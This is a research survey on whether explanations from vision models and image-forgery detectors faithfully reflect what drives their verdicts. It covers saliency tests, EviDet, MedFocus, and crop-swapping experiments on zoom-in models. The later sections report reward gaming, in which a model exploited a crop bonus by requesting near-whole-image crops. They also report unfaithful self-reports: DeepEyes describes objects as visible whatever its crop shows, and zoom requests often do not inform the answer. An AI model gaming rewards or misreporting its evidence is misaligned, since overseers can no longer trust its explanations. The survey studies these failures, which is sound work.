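In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers instead of editing the image. Some maps barely changed. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) cites this work as a reason not to treat such maps as decisive evidence. If a heatmap outlines the bollard equally well after the weights are randomized, it is probably tracing edges in the photo. The test can rule a method out, but it can't show that a method is right, since a map may change with the weights and still mark the wrong region.

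Deletion tests have a different weakness, which is that the edited images can look unlike anything in the detector's training data. If a grey rectangle covers one corner of a photo, the detector's confidence may fall because the picture is strange. To address this, Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trained a new model on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy points to missing information. But the result describes the new model, which may use different evidence from the original. If the original detector relied on shadows, a detector retrained without them might learn to use hands and stay just as accurate.

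Another response, taken in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), is to require that the edited image look real and that similar images also receive the new verdict. These requirements are meant to exclude tiny changes that fool one network without altering anything meaningful. To check this, the paper tests whether the edit also flips a second model's verdict. This test may be too strict for auditing a detector, because a second model may not share the first one's shortcuts.

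Realistic editing is especially awkward for testing detectors of AI-generated images, because the best editing tools are themselves image generators. Repainting the bollard's shadow fills that part of the photo with generated pixels, which the detector is built to detect, so the edit could add new evidence while removing the old.

### An evidence map that the classifier uses

In EviDet, Zhang and colleagues change the detector's internal features instead of editing pixels. The detector sorts images into real, fully synthetic and tampered (a real photo with an altered part). It divides each image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and gives each patch an evidence score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues count an artifact as evidence only if the classifier uses the score to compute the verdict and altering the corresponding features shifts the probability of "fake". A heatmap made after the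 verdict fails the first condition.

To find candidate artifacts, the system shrinks the image to 60%, 75% and 90% of its size, enlarges each copy again and measures how the fine detail changes. Image generators produce a picture by enlarging smaller internal representations, which leaves traces that resizing can bring out. On average, real photos changed about twice as much as fully synthetic images (0.0555 versus 0.0279), perhaps because resizing disturbs camera noise and natural texture, so a large change is not itself a sign of forgery. The useful information is in the spatial pattern of the changes, so the system combines these measurements with features from a general image encoder before scoring the patches.

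The classifier then works from a weighted average of the patch features *f*ᵢ:

pooled features = Σᵢ (1 + *e*ᵢ) *f*ᵢ / Σᵢ (1 + *e*ᵢ)

A patch with a score of 1 counts twice as much as a patch with a score of 0. The map therefore affects the calculation by design, but only moderately. A detector could still learn to classify images mostly from patches with a score of 0.

Zhang and colleagues add two training losses to discourage this. For each fake image that the detector already classifies as fake, the system turns the map into a soft mask:

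*M*ᵢ = σ((*e*ᵢ − *ē*) / τ)

Here *ē* is the average score, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharp the mask is. With an average of 0.3 and τ at 0.3, a patch with a score of 0.9 keeps 88% of its strength and a patch with a score of 0 keeps 27%. The "keep" version of the image multiplies each patch's features by *M*ᵢ, and the "drop" version multiplies them by 1 − *M*ᵢ. The classifier processes both, and training tries to reduce:

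*L*(keep) = −log P(fake | keep)

*L*(drop) = max(0, *m* − [P(fake | original) − P(fake | drop)])

The keep loss rewards sufficiency and the drop loss rewards comprehensiveness. By the end of training, the margin *m* is 0.15. With the probabilities from the street photo, the keep loss is −log 0.93, or about 0.07. The drop loss is 0 because the fall in probability, 0.55, exceeds the margin. If the probability without the cited patches had been 0.90, the drop loss would have been 0.10.

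These losses can improve in two ways. The map can move towards the evidence the classifier uses, or the classifier can come to rely on the patches the map already highlights. Holding the mask fixed during each update, as the system does, favours the second. Both bring the map and the verdict closer together, but the second does so by changing the classifier to fit the map.

Other parts of the training also shape the map. For tampered images, masks of the altered area guide it. For real images, training pushes the scores towards zero. For fully synthetic images, it only encourages higher scores where the resizing response is strong.

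On SID-Set, which has 300,000 images divided equally among the three types, EviDet was 99.4% accurate, compared with 97.1% for the best earlier detector. Its accuracy was 92.6% without the keep and drop losses, and 95.5% or 95.7% with only one of them. Tying the verdict to a map therefore did not reduce accuracy here, whereas some of the concept bottlenecks did. EviDet was 97.7% accurate on four diffusion generators absent from training, but 82.9% accurate on a different kind of generator, which builds an image in steps from coarse to fine.

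### Does the map matter to the verdict?

Zhang and colleagues compared several maps on the finished detector. For each map, they either kept only the top-ranked patches or removed them, always using the same number of patches. The table shows the average fall in fake probability.

| Map that ranks the patches | Fall when only these patches remain | Fall without these patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 0.054 |
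| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Encoder's attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Resizing response | 0.117 | 0.508 |
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |

Removing the patches in EviDet's map had by far the largest effect. Keeping them shows little, because random patches preserved the verdict just as well. One likely reason is that the test hides features rather than pixels. The encoder mixes information from the rest of the image into each patch's features, so hiding the features at the shadow's position, unlike erasing the shadow from the photo, can leave information about it in other patches' features.

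The comparison also favours EviDet's map because training taught this detector to lose confidence without those patches. A second experiment avoids that problem by using a detector trained without the keep and drop losses. Removing the top 5% of patches lowered the fake probability by 0.032, the top 20% by 0.404 and the top 50% by 0.710. Removing random patches never lowered it by more than 0.054. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies patches that affect the detector's verdict.

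The evidence is much weaker for a small box. Keeping only the top 5% of patches lowered the probability by 0.765, while keeping a random 5% lowered it by 0.020. On average, the top 5% were neither necessary for the verdict nor enough to support it. A box around one bollard's shadow would probably cover less than 5% of the street photo.

Zhang and colleagues also checked individual images that EviDet classified as fake, and 94.1% of the fully synthetic ones and 92.9% of the tampered ones passed both a keep test and a drop test. The drop test requires the probability of "fake" to fall by only 0.1, so an image could pass by going from 0.99 to 0.89 without its verdict changing. None of these checks covers the verdict "real", for which the map is supposed to be nearly empty.

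### From the map to a written explanation

EviDet's text is post-hoc, so it cannot influence the verdict. The researchers freeze the trained detector and give its patch features, its verdict and the evidence map to a language model.

A language model could ignore the map and repeat stock phrases about fakes. To prevent this, the system calculates the probability of each possible next token *v* twice, once with the real map and once with a map of zeros. It then scores the likeliest candidates:

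score(*v*) = log p(*v* | map) + α [log p(*v* | map) − log p(*v* | zeros)]

The second term raises the score of tokens that the map makes more probable. Suppose "lighting" has a probability of 0.40 with either the real map or zeros, while "shadow" has 0.30 with the real map and 0.10 with zeros. Ordinary decoding would rank "lighting" higher. With α at 1, as in the experiments, the score is equivalent to p(*v* | map)² / p(*v* | zeros), which is 0.40 for "lighting" and 0.90 for "shadow", so the system ranks "shadow" higher.

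On TriDF, this contrast lowered CHAIR, the share of claimed artifacts without support in the annotations, from 0.73 to 0.54. Coverage of the annotated artifacts rose from 0.25 to 0.39. The same frozen detector made the decisions in both conditions, so the improvement can't come from recognising more fakes and avoiding the penalty for missed ones. But 84% of the explanations produced with the contrast contained at least one unsupported claim.

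Neither CHAIR nor the keep and drop tests directly measure whether the text follows the map. Zhang and colleagues do not report giving the language model another picture's map to see whether the text changes to match, or erasing the regions the text names.

One of their failure cases shows why that link needs its own test. The detector correctly classified a street photo with an altered stop sign as tampered, and the map was strongest on the sign. But in the text, the altered region extended down the post and onto two pedestrians, well outside the true edit.

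### X-rays with a known decisive region

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps with boxes drawn by radiologists, only in cases where an edit had shown that the boxed area affected the model's answer.

They turned 6,170 annotated findings from three X-ray collections into questions that ask whether the image shows the finding. The correct answer was always "yes". For each of six vision-language models, they kept a question only if it passed three tests:

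- The model answered "yes" to the original X-ray.
- The answer changed after an editing model, RadEdit, repainted the boxed region without the finding.
- The answer stayed the same after RadEdit repainted the area outside the box, in two different ways.

This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they reasoned step by step first. In both modes, only about one in ten correct answers depended on the radiologists' region. Reasoning first made the models correct more often but did not raise that share.

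The other nine in ten may still have been right for good reasons. RadEdit may have failed to remove the finding, or the model may have used a sign that no box captures, such as the heart's width relative to the chest. But some models may have answered "yes" to almost everything. On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma3-4B was right 84.7% of the time, but 3.0% of its answers passed. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, was right 57.9% of the time, and 19.9% of its answers passed.

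Xiong and colleagues then used the selected cases to score 11 existing attribution methods and a new one, MedFocus. The table shows some of these methods' average IoU with the boxes when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for box coordinates | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
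| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention marked almost the entire image, so it covered virtually 100% of every target region. The fairly good scores in its row are therefore roughly what a box around the whole X-ray would get. Grad-CAM did worse than that on two of the three collections.

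How the heatmaps were turned into boxes accounts for some of the low scores. When the researchers tuned the cut-off for each model, the average for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, and occlusion rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. But marking almost everything averages about 26.3% on the same cases, so even the tuned methods did no better. IoU is also harsh here because it penalises a heatmap that marks only one corner of the box, even if that corner alone is enough to produce the model's verdict.

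The first row is the most relevant to detectors that draw their own boxes. When the researchers asked the models to locate the evidence for their answers, the coordinates were nearly useless, possibly because the models are bad at writing coordinates. When the models instead named the region in words and a separate tool outlined it, the overlap rose to 37.6%, 8.3% and 21.8%, again close to the overlap from marking the whole image.

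### Intervening on one part of the body at a time

MedFocus finds the decisive region by experiment. It outlines 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the heart, blacks out a box around each one in turn and measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes. For output tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the score for part *c* is:

Δ(*c*) = Σₜ max(0, log p(*y*ₜ | original image) − log p(*y*ₜ | image without *c*))

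MedFocus scores each part, along with four pairs such as both lungs together, and uses the one with the highest score as the explanation. If no part lowers the probability of the output by more than a quarter, MedFocus returns the whole image.

A control experiment tested whether the answer changes merely because a masked image looks strange. Blacking out the selected part reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 when a box of the same size was blacked out elsewhere. The location clearly matters, although the second figure suggests that a black box anywhere may lower the probability somewhat. The control box sits diagonally opposite the selected part, so it may also have covered real evidence, such as the same disease in the other lung.

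MedFocus has some advantages in this comparison. It finds regions by intervention, the method the researchers used to select the cases, and its 11 parts come from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it scored best. It was much less precise with small lesions. On VinDR-CXR, only 16% of the area it marked was inside the radiologists' boxes.

Xiong and colleagues also report that MedFocus returned the whole image less often when the models reasoned step by step. They suggest that reasoning encourages models to use anatomically meaningful evidence. But Δ adds up small losses over every token and never subtracts gains, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. If each of 100 tokens loses 0.003 in log probability, the total is 0.3, which is enough to cross the threshold. The text also names parts of the body, and removing a part from the image can make its name less probable without making the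 final answer less probable.

### Building text from features that drove the verdict

The language models in the public contest worked only from the image and the label, but two other methods generate post-hoc text from the classifier's internal features.

The first, TEXTER, comes from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026). It estimates how much each internal unit of the classifier contributed to the verdict and selects the top six. It then synthesises an image that strongly activates those units and compares the image with about 130 short descriptions written by language models. The three closest descriptions become the explanation. For a photo of a cat among furniture, TEXTER produced "whisker spots", while an earlier method that describes the whole image produced "cushions".

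Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the synthetic images preserve what the classifier had used. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave them the same label as the original photo 83% of the time. A transformer network did so only 11% of the time, but this rose to 99% when the researchers added a module that separates its features into simpler components.

TEXTER's explanations also vary with the classifier. Three networks gave the same label to a photo of a goldfish. TEXTER gave "bright orange coloration" as the explanation for the two that relied on colour, and "glass aquarium" for the third. If the third network relied on the aquarium, removing the tank from the photo should affect it more than the others, but the comparison doesn't include that edit.

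The supplement to *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports insertion and deletion tests, in which another model locates each phrase in the photo. TEXTER beat phrases chosen at random from the same list, but often only slightly. For ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.490 against 0.482, and the deletion score 0.280 against 0.300. The supplement notes that phrases such as "cat body" and "striped pattern" can refer to nearly the same pixels, so deleting a region can't show which description is right. The list also limits TEXTER's use on detectors, because if the decisive features are pixel traces with no everyday name, it will still return the three closest phrases.

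The other method has a language model write the explanation from the classifier's internal state. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) feeds the internal representation of a frozen classifier for combined images and text to a small language model, which learns from human examples how to write explanations. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the original label from the language model's output.

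Interchange interventions are used to train the copy to behave like the original. Each intervention runs one input through both networks, records the values of some neurons, and inserts those values while both networks process another input. Training rewards the two networks for giving the same answer after the swap. This is stricter than matching labels on ordinary inputs, because the networks must also respond alike to internal changes.

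Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the internal representation until the classifier's label changed, then checking whether the explainer's label changed to match. The full method did best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, on a score that combines this agreement with the share of usable outputs. For one classifier on e-SNLI-VE, it scored 76.2, against 42.9 for a version trained only to imitate human explanations.

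The score compares labels, so it doesn't test the reasons. In one example, a classifier was asked whether a photo showed a storm and answered "yes", with the explanation "yes because it is black and white". The paper presents this as exposing a shortcut. That may be right, and a colour version of the photo would easily test it, but the score would be the same if the explanation had mentioned clouds. The copied layers also receive the language model's numerical scores for its entire vocabulary rather than the finished sentence. As with leaky concept scores, those numbers could carry the label in a form readers don't see.

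### Spread-out evidence and redundant cues

Any test that removes a region assumes that the evidence is in a region. If a detector relies on compression history, erasing the bollard's shadow or any other small area will barely affect the verdict. The test would correctly rule out the explanation about the shadow, but it wouldn't reveal the real cause. To find it, a researcher has to change a property of the whole file, for example by compressing real and generated photos in the same way and checking whether the detector can still tell them apart.

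Redundant evidence can make a true explanation fail a removal test. Suppose the shadows of the bollard and the cyclist are both wrong, and either is enough for the verdict. Removing one leaves the fake probability at 0.94, while removing both lowers it to 0.30. Each shadow alone has a comprehensiveness of only 0.01, although the detector used both. A sufficiency test could reveal this, because keeping either shadow alone would preserve the verdict. Testing combinations also helps, as MedFocus does with a few pairs, but twenty regions have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

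The opposite happens when the flaw is a contradiction between the two shadows. Removing either shadow removes the contradiction and may change the verdict. An explanation that cites either the bollard's shadow or the cyclist's would then pass the test.

### Testing what the sentence says about the region

Deleting the shadow removes its direction, softness and colour together, so it can't show which of them affected the verdict. Testing the sentence beside the box requires editing the specific property it mentions.

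*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes such a procedure for vision-language models. The procedure extracts the objects, properties and spatial relations that an explanation cites, then uses an image editor to change one of them while preserving the rest of the scene. After checking that the edit stayed local and makes sense, it runs the model again and examines both the new answer and the new explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* adds the rule that an edit is inconclusive if it changes several meaningful things at once.

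For the street photo, a researcher could edit the bollard's shadow in two separate ways. The first edit rotates the shadow to agree with the sun and keeps its soft edge. The second keeps the original direction and sharpens the edge. If only the second edit changes the verdict to "real", the detector was using the shadow, but not because it pointed the wrong way. If the explanation for the rotated version still includes "the shadow points the wrong way", the model is repeating a phrase that no longer describes the picture.

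## Swapping the image crops that a model inspects before answering

Some vision-language models can zoom in while they reason. The model writes some text, then outputs the coordinates of a box. A program crops that region from the original image, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. The model then continues, and can request more crops before it answers. Given the street photo, a detector of this kind could zoom in on the bollard's shadow, comment on it and then give its verdict. The box is still a localisation claim, but it also determines which pixels the model receives next, so it is part of the process that leads to the verdict.

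This makes the claim easier to test. A researcher can leave the photo unchanged and replace only the close-up with a crop from elsewhere in the same photo. The test requires no masking or repainting, so it avoids the unnatural gaps and generated pixels that complicate tests on edited images.

Almost all of the evidence comes from visual question answering rather than classification. The most common test set, V*, has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photos, such as what a glove is made of. HR-Bench asks similar questions about even larger images. The models are open and have four to eight billion parameters.

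### Wrong crops and altered text

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that learned through reinforcement learning to zoom in on images. The researchers randomly moved and resized each crop box until its overlap with the original (IoU) was below 0.1, then gave the model the crop from the new box. In a separate test, they kept the original crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues had done with text-only models.

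Let *T* be the text, *V* the crops and *A* the answer, scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. E stands for the average over all questions, and do(·) marks the part that the researchers changed:

textual effect = E[*A* | do(*T*), *V*] − E[*A* | *T*, *V*]

visual effect = E[*A* | do(*V*), *T*] − E[*A* | *V*, *T*]

Each effect is therefore a change in accuracy. The table gives the results on V* in percentage points.

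| Model | Accuracy with nothing changed | Textual effect | Visual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.00% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | −8.20 | −1.64 |

DeepEyes answered a net 25 fewer of 191 questions correctly when the text was altered, and two fewer when the crops were wrong. The effect of wrong crops was not statistically significant for either model, on V* or on HR-Bench. Replacing the crops with random noise also made almost no difference.

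The original crops were often poor evidence. GPT-4o, given only the crops, could answer 59% of the V* questions from DeepEyes' crops and 41% from Pixel-Reasoner's. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner themselves were right far more often, presumably because they still had the whole photo.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence they retrieve. The small effects of swapping the crops support this, but the comparison with text is uneven. The mistake GPT-4o inserted into the text had to name one of the wrong options, so it suggested a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually shows an irrelevant part of the scene that doesn't suggest any answer.

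Keeping the text fixed can also hide a crop's real effect on the answer. Suppose the model receives a close-up of the glove and writes that it is rubber. If a researcher then swaps the close-up but keeps that remark, the model can still answer "rubber" from the remark, which came from the original crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the model write new text after each false crop.

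### Replacing every crop in a run

Wang and colleagues start from a causal graph with three routes to the answer. The image and question can determine the answer directly. The model's request for a crop can affect the answer through what the crop shows. It can also affect the answer regardless of what the crop shows. For example, asking for a closer look at a "rubber glove" might make the model more confident that the glove is rubber.

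They intervene at three levels. At the policy level, they compare the same model with and without the zoom tool. At the trajectory level, they replace every crop in a run with a random crop of the same shape from the same photo. At the step level, they replace a single crop and measure the immediate effect on the answer. The table shows accuracy on V* for the first two levels.

| Model | No zooming | Real crops | Random crops | Random-crop runs that hit the call limit |
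|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Replacing the inspected crops with random ones raised DeepEyes' accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered Mini-o3's by 64.2 points. Thyme's small change means little because Thyme zoomed in only about once every ten questions.

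The models' written responses also differed. In one example, DeepEyes received pure noise instead of a close-up of the glove and wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material like rubber. Mini-o3, given a random crop, wrote that it had missed the glove and tried another box. Mini-o3's average number of requests rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question because every new crop was also random. The limit was 12 requests, and a run that reached it without an answer counted as wrong.

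A repeat of the experiment separated missing answers from wrong ones by requiring the models to answer when they reached the limit. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 30.4% to 73.0%. Missing answers therefore account for 13.0 of the 64.2 points that Mini-o3 lost, and 42.6 of the 60.7 that Qwen3-VL-8B lost.

Wang and colleagues say that the remaining loss is consistent with missing useful evidence, but that other reactions to the false crops may contribute. Those reactions must be substantial, because even with forced answers, all three models that lost heavily did worse than they had without zooming. Real crops had raised Mini-o3's accuracy by only 5.5 points, so losing their benefit can't explain a fall of 51, and the long series of irrelevant pictures must also have done harm. The experiment shows that Mini-o3 responds to what its crops contain, but the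 size of the fall greatly overstates how much the real crops help.

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell less, to 61.8%, when the crops were replaced with plain black images, which are less misleading than random crops. In one run with a black image, the model treated it as a technical fault and answered from the original photo.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The step-level test measures how much one crop's content contributes. At a chosen point in the run, the researchers add the marker that normally introduces the answer and record the probability of each option. The gap *g* is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. They measure it before the request for a crop, after the real crop, and after a random crop that follows the same request:

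gain from the real crop = *g*(real) − *g*(before)

gain from a random crop = *g*(random) − *g*(before)

Visual Evidence Gain is the first quantity minus the second, which equals *g*(real) − *g*(random). The table shows the averages on V*, each rounded separately, so the last column can differ slightly from the result of subtracting the rounded figures.

| Model | Gain from the real crop | Gain from a random crop | Visual Evidence Gain |
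|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes's confidence in the correct answer rose by 0.412 after it zoomed in, but 0.359 of that gain also appeared when the crop was irrelevant. The remaining 0.053, or about 13%, came from what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly all of the gain came from the crop's content. Comparing confidence only before and after zooming would have made the crops seem twice as useful to DeepEyes as to Qwen3-VL-8B, even though their content contributed nearly four times as much to Qwen3-VL-8B's gain.

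*TACO* (2026) uses a before-and-after comparison to reward models for zooming. It explicitly avoids claiming that the comparison isolates the effect of the returned image, and DeepEyes' results show why that caution is necessary.

Some of the gain from random crops may come from the measurement itself. The "before" reading forces the model to answer just as it was about to zoom in, which is an unnatural point for an answer. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, acknowledge this problem with a similar measure of their own. The problem doesn't affect Visual Evidence Gain, because the "before" reading cancels out.

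### When the model was already confident

A crop can also add nothing because the model already had the right answer. The gap can't exceed 1, so if it is 0.96 before the model zooms in, even a perfect crop can raise it by only 0.04. Wang and colleagues call a request saturated if the gap was already above 0.95. The term covers only confidence in the correct answer, so a request that the model gets confidently wrong is not saturated.

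For Qwen3-VL-8B, 64% of requests were saturated and had a Visual Evidence Gain of about 0. The other 36% averaged 0.55, for an overall average of 0.36 × 0.55 = 0.198. The model made good use of crops when it needed them, but it usually requested them when it didn't. Saturation can't explain DeepEyes' low score in the same way, because only 37% of its requests were saturated and the rest averaged just 0.10.

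A box can still be a correct explanation when the request is saturated. The model may have recognised the glove in the whole photo and then zoomed in on it. The box would then correctly show where the evidence was, even though the close-up added nothing. Swapping a crop tests only the effect of the second look at a region, because the region remains visible in the original photo.

Showing a model a close-up of the relevant region can correct many of the answers it gets wrong from the whole image. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected questions that three models got wrong from the whole photo but right after receiving the correct region at full resolution. In one condition, the whole photo was first shrunk to about one-seventeenth of its original pixels. Simply enlarging the relevant part of that shrunken photo fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, depending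 on the test set, while enlarging a random part fixed 1% to 3%.

The enlargement spread the same pixels over more of the numerical vectors that represent the image. This added no detail, but it apparently made the pixels easier for the model to use. Ge and colleagues took the correct regions from human annotations and selected only failures that zooming could fix. Their figures therefore show what a well-chosen crop can do, but not how often models choose one.

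### Sorting runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues combine these measurements to sort each run into one of four groups:

- **No call:** the model never zooms in.
- **Calling without looking:** the model was saturated before its first request, or no crop in the run had a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helped, but the model kept zooming after it was saturated, or it reached the call limit.
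- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

| Model and test set | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, V* | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, V* | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3, V* | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 9.5% | 85.6% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
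| Qwen3-VL-8B, HR-Bench 4K | 29.8% | 58.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% |
| Mini-o3, HR-Bench 4K | 16.1% | 25.8% | 15.4% | 42.8% |

The calibrated runs account for most of the accuracy that zooming adds. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated runs were 36.2 points more accurate than the same model's direct answers to those questions. They made up 20.9% of all runs, so they added 7.6 points (0.209 × 36.2) to its overall accuracy. The other groups slightly reduced accuracy, which brought the total gain to 6.9 points. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool-use, because a higher average can make zooming seem helpful throughout when it helps in only a minority of runs.

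This result follows partly from how the runs were sorted. A run can count as calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely, so most of the improvements would likely fall in this group.

The name "calling without looking" also doesn't fit every run in its group. Visual Evidence Gain is negative when a crop pushes the model away from the correct answer. If all the crops in a run do that, none reaches 0.01, and the run counts as calling without looking even though the crops may have caused the mistake. This matters for Qwen3-VL-8B because, in its incorrect runs, even the most helpful crop had an average Visual Evidence Gain of −0.43.

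The models' text gives some independent support for the grouping. In about 58% of the runs labelled as calling without looking, the model wrote its final answer before it zoomed in, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. In those cases, the close-up followed a provisional answer, much like a post-hoc explanation.

### When the description doesn't match the crop

A person reading one of these runs sees the model's comments on each crop as well as the boxes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether those comments are true. They replaced the first crop in each V* run with one that either contained the object in question or did not, then checked whether the model reported the object as visible in its next passage.

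| Model | Reported an absent object as visible | Reported a visible object as absent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes nearly always reported that the object was there, whatever the crop showed, while CodeV nearly always reported that it was missing. Both models still answered about 85% of V* questions correctly in ordinary use.

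CodeV's result is especially relevant to detectors that learn to draw boxes where people would. Rewarding CodeV during training for zooming in on the right region did not teach it to describe the region correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly found that close-fitting crops don't guarantee good answers. DeepEyes tended to crop tightly around the annotated evidence without gaining accuracy, while the Qwen3-VL models did well with looser crops.

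### Do the training rewards cause the problem?

Two proposed explanations for these failures concern the rewards used in training. Liu and colleagues argue that developers reward models for including crops, whether or not the crops show anything useful. Wang and colleagues suspect rewards that depend only on the final answer, because the same answer gets the same reward whether the crop was useless or decisive. They say that testing this hypothesis would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

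Liu and colleagues had already compared several rewards using the same starting model. Their own reward adds a bonus to the usual ones for a correct answer and the right format:

bonus = 0.5 × *s* × *m*

Here *s* is 1 if a separate model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise, so insufficient crops get no bonus. The term *m* is the average amount of image material retrieved in a group of responses divided by the amount in this response, capped at 2. If the crops are sufficient and half the average size, the bonus is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. If they are sufficient but twice the average size, it is 0.25.

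The table shows how often GPT-4o could answer V* questions from the crops alone, and how large the crops were in total.

| Reward | Crops sufficient | Total crop area, as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 28.8% | 15% |
| The same, plus a reward for using crops | 7.9% | 8% |
| The same, plus a bonus for sufficient crops of any size | 58.1% | 199% |
| The same, plus a bonus for sufficient and small crops | 75.9% | 4% |

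Rewarding the model for using crops made the crops much worse, which supports the researchers' explanation. Without the size term, the model exploited the bonus by requesting two crops that each covered nearly the whole photo.

The full bonus produced much better crops, but the model's answers still depended on them only slightly. Wrong crops lowered its accuracy on V* by 3.66 points, or seven questions out of 191. This drop was statistically significant but much smaller than the 17.80-point drop from altered text. The bonus rewards crops that would allow another model to answer, which is a form of grounding, but it does not require the model itself to use them.

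Peng and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the one Wang and colleagues had asked for. They measured how much each crop raised the probability of the right answer compared with answering immediately and with seeing random patches, and credited the crop with the smaller gain. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.70 with an immediate answer, 0.85 after random patches and 0.90 after the real crop, the gains are 0.20 and 0.05, so the credit is 0.05. They call the request for a crop spurious if its credit does not exceed a small threshold.

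They then trained copies of one model with the same questions and training budget but different rewards. The table shows the results on V*.

| Training | Accuracy | Spurious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.7% | 88.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| Added reward when zooming turns a wrong answer into a right one | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Added reward for crops that pass both comparisons, with a charge for others | 89.5% | 31.4% |

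The starting model had learned to zoom by imitating sample runs, and most of its zoom requests were already spurious. So rewarding correct answers did not create the problem in this experiment, but it did very little to fix it, whereas the last reward fixed much more.

The measure of spurious requests uses the same comparisons as that reward, so it favours the last model. A separate check gave a similar result. When the researchers stopped each run after the first crop and made the model answer, the last model was 11.0 points more accurate with a real crop than with a random patch. The difference was less than two points for the starting model and the one rewarded only for correct answers.

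A model can earn more reward for correct answers without learning to use its crops. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a zoom tool and rewarded only correct answers. By their measure, more than 70% of the change in performance during training also appeared with the tool switched off. The models had mainly become better at answering from the whole photo. Adding a simple bonus for zooming mostly changed how often the models zoomed rather than how well they corrected hard mistakes.

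Zhao and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the training questions. If the model can answer a question from the whole photo, it can ignore the close-up and still earn the reward. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% as the rate at which it reported absent objects as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%.

To address this, the researchers kept choosing questions that the current model answered better with the correct crop than without it. They also rewarded the model for answering directly when it could do so reliably. The resulting model correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. Removing both the question selection and the added reward lowered this only to 91.9%, whereas removing an earlier stage, in which the model imitated 1,000 worked examples, lowered it to 51.9%. The examples therefore mattered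 far more than the choice of questions for describing crops accurately, which weakens the case that unsuitable questions are the main cause.

### Swapping crops in an image detector

The closest equivalent for a detector is the experiment in which random crops made the verdicts of *Locate-Then-Examine* less accurate. That detector was therefore sensitive to its crops, like Mini-o3 and unlike DeepEyes, which ignored them. The result comes from one family of detectors, so others could behave like either model.

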